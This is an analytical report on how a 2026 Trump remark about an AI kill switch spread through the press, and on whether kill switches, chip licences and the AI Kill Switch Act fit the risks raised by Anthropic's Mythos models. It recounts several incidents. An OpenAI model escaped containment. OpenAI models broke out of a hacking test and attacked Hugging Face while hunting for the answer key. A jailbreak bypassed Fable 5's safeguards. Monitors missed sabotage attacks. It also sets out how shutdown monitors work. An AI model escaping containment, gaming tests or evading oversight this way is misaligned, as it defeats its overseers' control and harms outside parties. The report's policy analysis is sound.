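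Another Indian publication, the daily Financial Express, also connected the remark with the alarm about Mythos.

### Mythos moves into the headline

CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, was interested in Mythos because crypto exchanges wanted to use it. Its article *Anthropic Mythos*, by Adeyemi, combined that story with Trump's remark. The headline begins with the model's name, followed by Trump backing an AI "kill switch" as crypto firms seek access. About half of the article is about the exchanges. Adeyemi cites a report by The Information that Coinbase and Binance were both trying to get the model. Coinbase's security chief expected it to speed up both attacks and defence.

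The body of the article is more careful than the headline. Adeyemi wrote that Trump "agreed" that the government should have some safeguards, "possibly in the form of a kill switch". "Agreed" is a good choice because it makes clear that the idea came from someone else. "Possibly" is odd, since Trump had not hedged on that point. Adeyemi may have been trying to make sense of the merged question in the Reuters story, which leaves it unclear whether Trump was agreeing to safeguards, a kill switch or both. He was probably working from that story and not from the interview, since he used only quotations that Reuters had used and repeated its phrase "safeguards on AI technology".

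He also mentioned the official warnings to banks, citing earlier coverage on his own site, but gave no sign of knowing that Bartiromo had linked the warnings to Trump's answer. He wrote only that Trump had spoken "amid talks" about the risk from Mythos, and that Trump's comments "follow the release" of the model.

The website of the crypto exchange MEXC carried a copy of the article that opens with the same words but has a different headline, BitcoinEthereumNews' *Trump Backs AI ‘Kill Switch’ as Crypto Firms Seek Access*. That headline puts Trump first and Mythos last, as what the crypto firms want. CoinGape marks its own version as updated, so the copy may preserve an earlier headline. Moving "Anthropic Mythos" to the front made the story seem to be about a president responding to a particular model, rather than two events in the same week.

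### "Agreed", "backs" and "call"

"Agreed" implies that somebody made a proposal and Trump accepted it. "Backs" doesn't show who made the proposal, but suggests that he would use some of his influence to support it. "Calls for" implies that he brought up the idea and wants someone to act.

"Backs" is defensible, since someone who says there should be a kill switch does support having one, at least in the sense of thinking it a good idea. CoinGape's headline is in one respect closer to the interview than Reuters's, because Trump's words fit the question about the kill switch better than the question about government safeguards. But both headlines leave out that he was replying to a suggestion. Devdiscourse's *Trump Advocates AI Safeguards in Banking Amidst Cybersecurity Concerns* goes further, because advocating something usually takes more than one short answer.

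The biggest change to the remark came through the Future of Life Institute, which reported that Trump had said it "when asked" and then called it his "support". The aggregator PulseAugur summarised the institute's statement under the title *Future of Life Institute backs Trump's call for AI hardware kill switch*. The title presented the remark as a call for a switch built into hardware, but Trump had said nothing about chips. The hardware idea came from the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, who had argued that software controls would not be enough. The summary also describes Trump as a former president, so probably nobody checked it carefully.

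These are minor outlets, and their reports show only how a quotation can change when writers rewrite each other's work. Each writer made the previous version slightly shorter or stronger, and none seems to have gone back to the interview, where the limit to "some" agents would have been easy to find.

### A commentary two weeks later

On 29 April, Project Syndicate published *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, a commentary by Ngaire Woods, who studies global governance at Oxford. Woods (2026) used the remark to support her call for governments to regulate AI and prepare together for attacks. She wrote that even Trump, an "enthusiastic deregulator", had conceded that there should be a kill switch "when news about Mythos broke", and linked to the Reuters story.

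"Conceded" is fair, since it implies that someone else put the point to Trump. Woods is less precise about the timing. Trump spoke a week after Anthropic announced the model and almost three weeks after the leak. Reuters had correctly written that the comments "came after" experts' warnings. Woods's "when" leaves out that gap, and her "even" implies that the news was strong enough to move a man who normally opposes regulation. Her sentence strongly implies that Mythos changed his mind, though she doesn't state it.

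She relied on the remark more than the news reports did. She argued that people who had long resisted regulation were now asking for it, and Trump was her most striking example. A three-word answer followed by praise for the industry is thin evidence of such a change. However, her proposals for regulation and international cooperation don't depend on the remark, and she went on to argue that no simple kill switch existed.

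The table compares the four main versions. None of them kept "some of these AI agents", the "but" or "not systemic".

| Report | Headline | The kill-switch question | Trump's optimism about AI | First mention of Mythos | Link to Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 15 April | "Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks" | Paraphrased and merged with the one on safeguards | In the first two paragraphs | Fifth paragraph | "came after" |
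| Business Today, 16 April | "AI makes banking 'better, safer and more secure': US President Donald Trump" | Missing | In the headline | Fifth paragraph | "came after" |
| Adeyemi, CoinGape | "Anthropic Mythos: Trump Backs AI 'Kill Switch' as Crypto Firms Seek Access" (shortened) | Implied by "agreed" | In the body | Headline | "amid", "follow" |
| Woods, 29 April | "Living Without an AI Kill Switch" | Implied by "conceded" | Missing | First paragraph | "when news about Mythos broke" |

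### Timing and cause

Saying that the remark "came after" an event establishes only the order of the two. Trump's remark on the kill switch also came after the flight of Artemis II, which had just taken astronauts around the Moon and for which Bartiromo congratulated him in the same interview. No reporter mentioned the flight, because it had no apparent connection to the remark. Readers sensibly assume that reporters have a reason for putting a particular earlier event beside a quotation, so a link of timing suggests a cause even when the reporter hasn't shown one.

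To say that Mythos caused something, a reporter would need grounds for thinking it would have gone differently without Mythos, and those grounds depend on which event is being explained. There is good evidence that Mythos led to Bartiromo's questions about the banks, because she cited the emergency meeting herself, and the kill-switch question followed directly from them. She might have asked about AI agents anyway, but she probably wouldn't have reached the subject through questions about the banks.

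The evidence linking Trump's answer to Mythos is much weaker. He didn't name Mythos or Anthropic, and he gave no reason for saying yes. The news reports linked Mythos to his "comments" or "remarks", meaning his answer, rather than to the question, where the connection is plain.

Chiacu and Heavey were right to mention the alarm about Mythos, as were Adeyemi and Business Today. Chiacu and Heavey did not claim that the alarm had caused the remark. Bartiromo had made the connection on air, so the press did not invent it, although the only stated link was one of timing.

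The shortened versions still misled people about Trump. Someone who read only CoinGape's headline could reasonably believe that he had heard about Mythos, become alarmed and decided that AI needed a kill switch, while someone who read only Business Today could believe that he trusted AI with the banking system. Both impressions came from the same few sentences of the interview, and neither reader would have learned that he had denied that the threat was systemic.

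### Writers who left the remark out

Some journalists wrote about Trump and Mythos without using the remark. Later in April, GZERO Media examined whether the model might push the administration to reverse its position on regulation, the issue on which a presidential call for a kill switch would have mattered most. The article cites the bank chiefs' meeting, talks between the administration and Amodei, and voters' growing dislike of AI, but not the interview. The writer may have missed it, or may have considered a brief television answer weak evidence compared with what officials were doing.

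A different story about Anthropic and a kill switch appeared on 22 April. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and could not see how the Pentagon used them. Anthropic was answering the old accusation that it might sabotage military operations, not replying to Trump. The filing concerned Claude on the Pentagon's systems, not a switch for dangerous AI agents. But anyone who had seen "Trump Backs AI 'Kill Switch'" under the name of Anthropic's model a week earlier could easily have mistaken the filing for a refusal.

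## From 16 April: would a kill switch have met the risks raised by Mythos?

In the Future of Life Institute's statement of 16 April, Anthony Aguirre called Trump "exactly right". He said advanced AI systems needed a robust off-switch "to ensure humans never lose control over them". His main evidence was Mythos, which he said had shown how vulnerable the economy and the financial system were to AI hacking.

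A kill switch doesn't quite match the risk in that evidence. The fear about the banks was that criminals would misuse a model to break in, whereas people usually propose kill switches against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, has the same purpose. One of its sponsors wanted the government to be able to shut down "rogue AI models", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

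The two dangers differ in who wants to stop the agent. If a bank's own agent starts deleting files without being asked, the people running it want to stop it and can use any switch within their reach. If a criminal is using an agent to rob the bank, the agent is doing what the criminal wants, so a switch can help only if somebody else holds it, notices the attack and works out which user is responsible.

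Aguirre was also thinking of systems far more capable than Mythos, systems the institute believes nobody should build. He had some reason to connect the two dangers, because a model that is good at breaking into computers would also be harder to contain if it acted against its owners' wishes. But Bartiromo had asked Trump about "bad actors" and banks, and the value of a kill switch against that threat depends a great deal on where it is.

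### How an attack would run

Suppose a criminal buys a stolen password for a bank's network and sets an agent to work there, running on a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The model writes a command, and a program on the criminal's computer runs it against the bank and sends the result back to the model, which writes the next command. Cutting the agent off from the model breaks this loop.

A kill switch does not undo what a model has already done. An exploit is an ordinary program, so one that the model has already written will still work after the model is shut down, and stolen customer records will not be recovered. To be of much use, the switch has to be used during the attack. In AISI's hardest test, even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took about five hours, which gives a rough idea of how long an attack might last.

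### The company's own servers

Most customers of an AI company use its model by sending requests over the internet to computers that the company runs or rents. They don't have a copy of the model themselves. If the company stops answering requests, the criminal's agent gets no further commands, but every other customer loses the service too.

Switching off Mythos Preview for everyone would have been a bad way to protect banks in April. No criminal was known to have the model, and several large banks were using it to find flaws in their own systems. They would have lost a useful tool, and within weeks an attacker could have turned to GPT-5.5 instead.

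OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a central system for stopping models on the company's own computers. The system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room* page, it tracks all research work in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because this software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI hopes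 to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on Control Room until it works again.

OpenAI had good reason to improve its shutdown controls. On 20 September one of its research models got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, more than half the time GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest break-in, until someone stopped it by hand.

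A delay of 35 seconds would hardly matter in an attack lasting several hours. Noticing the attack and deciding to act take much longer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's procedure in September, under which staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also said that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into the AI model-sharing website Hugging Face in July. If that is right, someone could have stopped the break-in with even a slow switch.

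Control Room would not have stopped the criminal in the example, however, because it covers OpenAI's research and not the services the company sells. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says those services run on a more centralised system with separate arrangements for taking models offline. Control Room is evidence that a company can stop its own models quickly, which matters for loss of control, but not that it can identify a bank robber among its customers.

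### One account or one agent

A narrower switch cuts off a single customer or agent. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has built one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials, such as passwords, that the agent needs.

A bank could use such a product on its own agents. If the criminal tricked one of them into sending money abroad, the bank could stop that agent and leave the others running. But the product could not stop an agent the criminal ran on his own computer, because he would have no reason to install it.

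The AI company could still suspend the attacker's account. This switch best addresses the fear about the banks, since it stops the attacker and hardly anyone else. But the company must first recognise him, and a security tester working for the bank would send many of the same requests.

Monitoring also misses a lot. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for sabotage on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. The tests involved a model misbehaving inside the company, so the results for criminal customers could be better or worse, but they are a reason not to assume that someone will always know when to use a kill switch.

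A criminal who loses one account can open another under a false name or buy access from an illegal reseller, as some attackers were doing this autumn. Suspending the account is still worthwhile because it delays him, and the bank may need only a few hours to find the stolen password and cancel it.

### A copy in someone else's hands

None of these switches works once a copy of the model has left the company's control. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it. A week after Trump's remark, Anthropic explained to a federal appeals court in Washington what this meant for its models on the Pentagon's classified systems.

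Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), dated 22 April, quoted testimony that the company had "no back door or remote kill switch" for those models, and that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to change or stop them. Judge Lin had reviewed much the same evidence in March.

This mattered because the supply-chain designation depended on the fear of sabotage. Michael had written that the company's terms of use gave it an "operational veto" over the armed forces. If Anthropic could not interfere, the dispute was only a disagreement with a customer about contract terms. Anthropic added that it had offered to disclaim any veto in the contract. It argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint and done the damage secretly.

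In a newer declaration, Michael listed ways in which he still believed Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. One involved Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company replied that these engineers could reach a deployed model only if the Pentagon gave them access, and would then be working under its supervision.

By the 19 May hearing, the kill switch mattered less to the case. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas telling the court to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time". He thought the Pentagon still had a legitimate worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Henderson was unconvinced and said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according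 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The filing shows how little a developer can do about a copy of its model on someone else's machines, even when it knows the customer and has a detailed contract. It does not mean that the company could not cut off a customer who reached Claude over the internet.

The criminal in the example would be just as far out of the developer's reach if he used a stolen or freely downloadable model, and by November attackers were already using cheap open models. If he rented his computers from a cloud company, that company could close his account. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work over several others. A provider's records also don't cover privately owned computers.

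### The chips

Every copy of a model has to run on chips, and Aguirre wanted controls there because "we cannot rely on software-based safety measures alone". He said that AI chips already had the kind of security features that let people shut down an iPhone remotely, and that these could contain a model or stop it running. His essay Keep the Future Human describes chips that could shut down outside an approved location, refuse to connect to chips that are not on a list, or do only as much computing as their owner is licensed for.

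Aguirre also said that the Future of Life Institute had "prototyped these capabilities itself", so chip companies could surely do it too. The statement did not describe the prototypes. The institute's earlier project page, *Hardware Backed Compute Governance*, described a proof of concept for secure AI deployment with the company Mithril Security. The page argued that processors such as NVIDIA's H100 already had the necessary hardware, but few people had built governance tools on it.

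A prototype that works for a cooperative owner is much easier to build than a switch that a determined owner cannot remove. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use, and found that enforcement built into chips was among the least mature. He was also doubtful about adapting chips' existing performance counters, because chipmakers designed them for finding faults and the software that controls a chip can access them. So Aguirre was right that useful parts exist, but "entirely feasible" was too confident if he meant a switch that would withstand attack.

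Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, offers a design for a tougher one. An "off" signal could not reach a chip that someone had hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore uses a dead-man's switch, as the institute had in its 2025 proposal to the White House. It works in five steps:

1. When the chip starts, it has an allowance of zero and cannot do its main work.
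2. A small circuit in the chip, called a security block, generates a random number and sends it to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs that number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. Because the number is new each time, an old licence won't work again.
4. The security block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops the part of the chip that it controls.

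Petrie would put thousands of these blocks in every chip, so that a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, about half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

This might stop a hidden data centre, but it would do little to protect the bank. Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and one criminal needs far fewer. The blocks count operations but can't detect their purpose, so a licensed chip would run an attack just as it would run a medical scan. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, in case the connection to the issuer fails. Even if the issuer identified the criminal's chips at once and refused to renew their licences, the attack might be over before the chips stopped.

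Such chips could not have been ready in any case. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun on the day of Aguirre's statement, that would have happened in late 2031 at the earliest. The case for starting is stronger for someone worried about the systems of the 2030s, as Aguirre was. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has also called for kill switches in hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

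### Is there a button to press?

Axios wrote in September that there was "no actual red button" for AI. A company can turn off a server, but powerful systems run on many computers at once, and there is "no single plug to pull".

This is a good objection to the phrase "kill switch" but a weaker one to the idea. Supporters don't need one button, since a company can combine monitoring with ways to stop an agent and block its passwords. Control Room stops jobs across OpenAI's research computers without anyone unplugging them. A government would find it harder to stop a widely used model, because it would have to reach the developer, the cloud companies that host the model and everyone with their own copy, some of them abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed operating licences for chips in 2024, accepted that countries with access to advanced chips would need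 to coordinate.

### Who else might press it?

A switch that could stop dangerous AI would also attract people who want to cause damage. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called kill switches in chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

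In the same August 2025 article, NVIDIA rejected the smartphone comparison that Aguirre later used. A phone's owner chooses whether to turn on remote wiping and controls it afterwards, but a chip's owner could not remove a built-in switch. That is a real difference, although NVIDIA also has an interest in selling chips that foreign customers trust.

Petrie warns that a thief with the secret key could issue unlimited licences, and that someone who destroyed every copy of the key could disable the chips for good. He proposes requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the key, giving different batches of chips different keys, and having the issuer keep backups in several places. These measures would make an attack harder, and they address part of NVIDIA's complaint about a single point of failure.

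They don't settle who should hold the keys, which Petrie leaves outside his design. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows why people might distrust either a company or the government with them. The Pentagon feared that a company would use a switch against the government. But a government that would punish a company for criticism, as Judge Lin thought this one had, might also misuse a switch. Requiring a court or a second agency to approve each shutdown would make abuse less likely, but every approval takes time, and the criminal at the bank may need only a few hours.

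### The damage from switching off

Stopping a system that many people rely on can itself do harm. NVIDIA says its processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. The title of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* states an extreme version of this objection. A milder version has a precedent in the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which did damage without any attacker.

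The harm depends on how much the switch stops. Licence circuits could go in the chips of large AI data centres and be left out of hospital scanners. Even in a data centre, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that fully shutting down a chip is too drastic, because it would interrupt other work on the same system and because some threats don't require a complete halt. It proposes chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow it down only when necessary.

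Slowing a model might give a bank's staff time to catch up with an intruder, but it would also slow any defender using the same chips. A bank that relies on AI to watch its network could lose that protection during an attack, and an attacker who knew this might try to trigger the switch. Stopping a single agent is much safer, but if the bank halts one halfway through a batch of payments, someone still has to find out which payments went through.

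## 17 April to December: what became of the idea

By December no federal law required AI companies to be able to shut down their models. But the government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models for part of June, and two members of the House had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The worry about hacking that Mythos Preview raised in April contributed to both, though Trump's answer to Bartiromo seems to have had little or no influence.

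### The White House and Amodei

On Friday 17 April, two days after Fox Business broadcast the interview, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet Dario Amodei. Boak and O'Brien reported that she wanted to sound him out about Mythos Preview. Their report covered the Pentagon dispute and quoted Trump's February vow not to do business with Anthropic again, but it did not mention that he had just said there should be a kill switch.

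A White House official said anonymously that the administration was talking to the leading AI companies about their models and about software security. The official added that any new technology the government might use would need a period of technical evaluation. Such an evaluation, which a careful customer would also ask for, would not prevent anyone else from using a model or give officials a way to stop one.

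By then even some of Anthropic's opponents took Mythos seriously. Sacks said people had to ask whether this was part of the company's "Chicken Little routine", but he judged it "more on the real side". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same week that Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and China to have open-weight ones within a year and a half. If he was right, a policy about Mythos alone would soon be out of date, and the government needed a way to handle each new model.

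### An executive order without licences

Officials drafted an executive order along these lines in the spring. Its first version would have created a voluntary system for reporting releases of advanced AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. In May Trump put off signing it because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He had also brought up that lead in April, immediately after saying "There should be" about a kill switch.

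A few weeks later the White House issued a slimmed-down order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission to release a model, and the government could later withdraw that permission. Governments ordinarily use this power to ground unsafe aircraft and close insolvent banks. The White House therefore gave up the most obvious legal basis for a kill switch of its own.

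The order did call for some vetting. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from August, federal agencies had to plan for the security of frontier models and for cyber defences that use AI. Several agencies also had to design a framework for reviewing such models before their public release. A White House official said the agencies had finished by the 1 August deadline and were discussing the next steps with the industry, but the text was still secret on 6 August.

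Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had already agreed to show new AI tools to the authorities before release. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) noted that the agreement was voluntary and did not require them to build a kill switch.

The interest in cyber defence suggests that the alarm over Mythos Preview influenced the order. In March the White House had asked Congress for little more than enough expertise to understand frontier models, and by June it wanted to review them before release. But the link to Mythos Preview is an inference from the timing. Axios mentioned neither the model nor the interview in its account of the two versions, and it gave China as the only motive for the delay.

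### 12 June: the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. A few days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department put both under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology.

The stated reason was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety rules. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the model could then find vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. This was close to what people had feared in April. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back because it lacked good enough safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards threatened the main precaution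 that made a public release defensible.

Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". According to The Week's *US order to restrict Claude backfires* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that worked on certain requests to analyse code but did not unlock everything the model could do. Nobody had shown Anthropic any harmful results, and the company had checked that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do similar things.

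That last point is a good argument against singling out Anthropic, since a criminal could have used the other model, but it does little to show that the ability was harmless. It is hard to say how serious the jailbreak was, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

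### Why people called it a kill switch

Foreign politicians saw the shutdown mainly as proof that Washington could take AI away from them. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that the United States had in effect used what some called a "kill switch", the ability to cut off foreign access to American AI. The idea was already familiar in the European Union, which gets more than 80% of its technology from outside its borders. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, said Europeans had always known that they depended on American technology but had never before been on the side that "has to face the kill switch".

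G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week. French president Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

Bartiromo had asked Trump about a switch to protect people from AI agents, while Macron and the others wanted protection from whoever controlled the switch. Many news stories in June mentioned Trump and an "AI kill switch", but most were not about the kind he had endorsed in April.

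Still, the order is the best example so far of how the American government might use a kill switch against the kind of risk Mythos Preview raised. Officials worried that people would use a model to hack, and within about a day nobody could use it. More than 170 technology executives soon complained in an open letter that the government had deprived cyber defenders of their strongest tools. The research firm Gartner noted that no government had before blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and it expected other governments to follow. Critics quoted by Axios said the move was in effect a licensing system, introduced soon after the White House had forbidden one.

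The Future of Life Institute had called Trump "exactly right" in April, but its head of European policy, Risto Uuk, told DW that the order was "hasty and uninformed". He wanted clear and stronger rules, because safety should not depend on "a single firm's goodwill on a given week", though he did not object to stopping dangerous models.

The controls were still in force on 19 June. Later that month the Commerce Department lifted them and Anthropic made the models available again, so the shutdown lasted at least a week but less than three. Roll Call reported no conditions for the change. The reversal alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had closed the hole or officials had decided that it was never large.

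The order concerned the hacking skills of the Mythos line of models, though not Mythos Preview itself. None of the accounts by Axios, DW, Nolan or Roll Call connected it with Trump's April remark. In the statement Axios printed, White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the administration's approach by citing national security and America's lead in AI, and did not say that Trump had supported a kill switch.

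### July: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

The next shutdown debate began with a test at OpenAI. To measure how well its models could hack, the company put them in a closed environment with just enough internet access to download software tools. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability, used it to reach the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. Lieu (2026) explained in *AI is already too powerful* that the models were looking for the answer key to the test and took tens of thousands of actions while getting it.

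The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, were loose for four days. They used exposed logins to get into at least four other online services and targeted a customer of another AI company. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and called it "unprecedented".

After the disclosure, Anthropic looked through its own hacking tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had got into the systems of outside companies. A contractor had given these models internet access by mistake, so they had not had to break out.

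The fear in April was that criminals would use a model, but no human attacker was involved at Hugging Face. OpenAI had told its models to hack only inside the test, but they went on to attack a real company. Bartiromo's April phrase "some of these AI agents" fitted this case much better than it had fitted the talk of bank robbers.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) quoted Lieu as saying that it dealt with a model that had "gone rogue". But the copy on Lieu's website, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is timestamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so Lieu and Moran must have been working on it already, though the break-in gave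 them a striking example and a reason to hurry.

Their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), also cites the events of June, describing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as so advanced that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. This documents a link between the Mythos models and the bill, through the June order. The announcement doesn't mention Trump, which is a little surprising because his public support would have been useful to a Democrat looking for Republican votes. Lieu may not have known about Trump's April answer, or may have thought it too slight to quote.

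The bill would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, but only if the company offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exclude any new model, since a model released in June would have earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires the secretary to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

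Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Of these powers, suspending accounts would matter most against a criminal with a subscription, and it covers anyone who seems likely to break the law or the company's terms of service.

The secretary could also order a shutdown. This would work as follows:

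1. The secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and decides that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable. It must also keep a copy of the model and its records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has obeyed.
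4. The department checks this, for example by inspecting the site, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but has to obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

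The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. An AI system might sabotage an instruction to shut it down, or hide its abilities or actions from the people monitoring it. It might cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage by behaving in a way that its developer or operator did not intend. The fourth kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents that happen during structured testing do not count.

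The table applies these definitions to the cases people worried about in 2026. Its answers are interpretations of the text, and a court might disagree.

| Case | Could the secretary order a shutdown? |
|---|---|
| A model on sale to the public hides its actions from its monitors | Yes |
| A criminal uses a model to rob a bank | Probably only if the damage reached $100 million |
| Researchers find a way round a model's safeguards, as with Fable 5 | Probably not, since no incident has happened yet |
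| Models break out of a company's own test, as at OpenAI | Doubtful, because of the exception for testing |

All the examples in the bill's definition of loss of control are of systems that disobey, such as one that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission. A model that helps someone rob a bank is obeying that person. A lawyer for the government could still argue that the robbery is a loss of control, because no developer intends its model to rob banks.

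Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised the problem with applying the bill to the OpenAI case. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The point about testing has an answer, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and the environment was hardly controlled once the models had reached Hugging Face.

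Lieu and Moran said their bill addressed the problems behind both the June order and the July break-in, but it would have helped less than they suggested. The problem in June was the lack of a suitable law, since Anthropic had no trouble turning its models off. It is unclear whether the bill's emergency power would have covered a jailbreak that had done no known harm. The bill might not have applied to the July break-in at all. It is best suited to a case that had not yet occurred in public, in which a widely used AI system resists its owners.

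The Future of Life Institute and several other AI safety campaign groups supported the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that it would help the industry, because companies able to stop their agents could sell them for riskier work. Clark had told the BBC in June that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's office. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, preferred compulsory monitoring. He said that AI systems did not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that the debate showed how "nontechnical" some people were.

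### September: "a little gear"

Trump returned to the subject in September, when several Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humanity. He said people would "always have something to stop them", meaning robots, and added, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." He then imagined somebody deciding he really didn't like a particular robot. Axios took this as a hint at kill switches, which seems fair.

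Of his later remarks, this is the most like the April one, though he was more relaxed. In April he had agreed that a kill switch should exist, but now he assumed that one would and described it as a reason not to worry. He did not say who would build the gear, and nothing in the quotation suggests he thought a law was necessary.

The warnings intensified on 12 September, when Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of AI. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him about the pace.

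Trump first replied that AI would bring "more good than bad", as Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* early on Monday 14 September. He had told Bartiromo much the same five months earlier. In a series of angrier posts later that Monday, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and asked why the leaders of an industry would want rules that could bankrupt them. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) noted that he was answering Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, all of whom wanted more government oversight.

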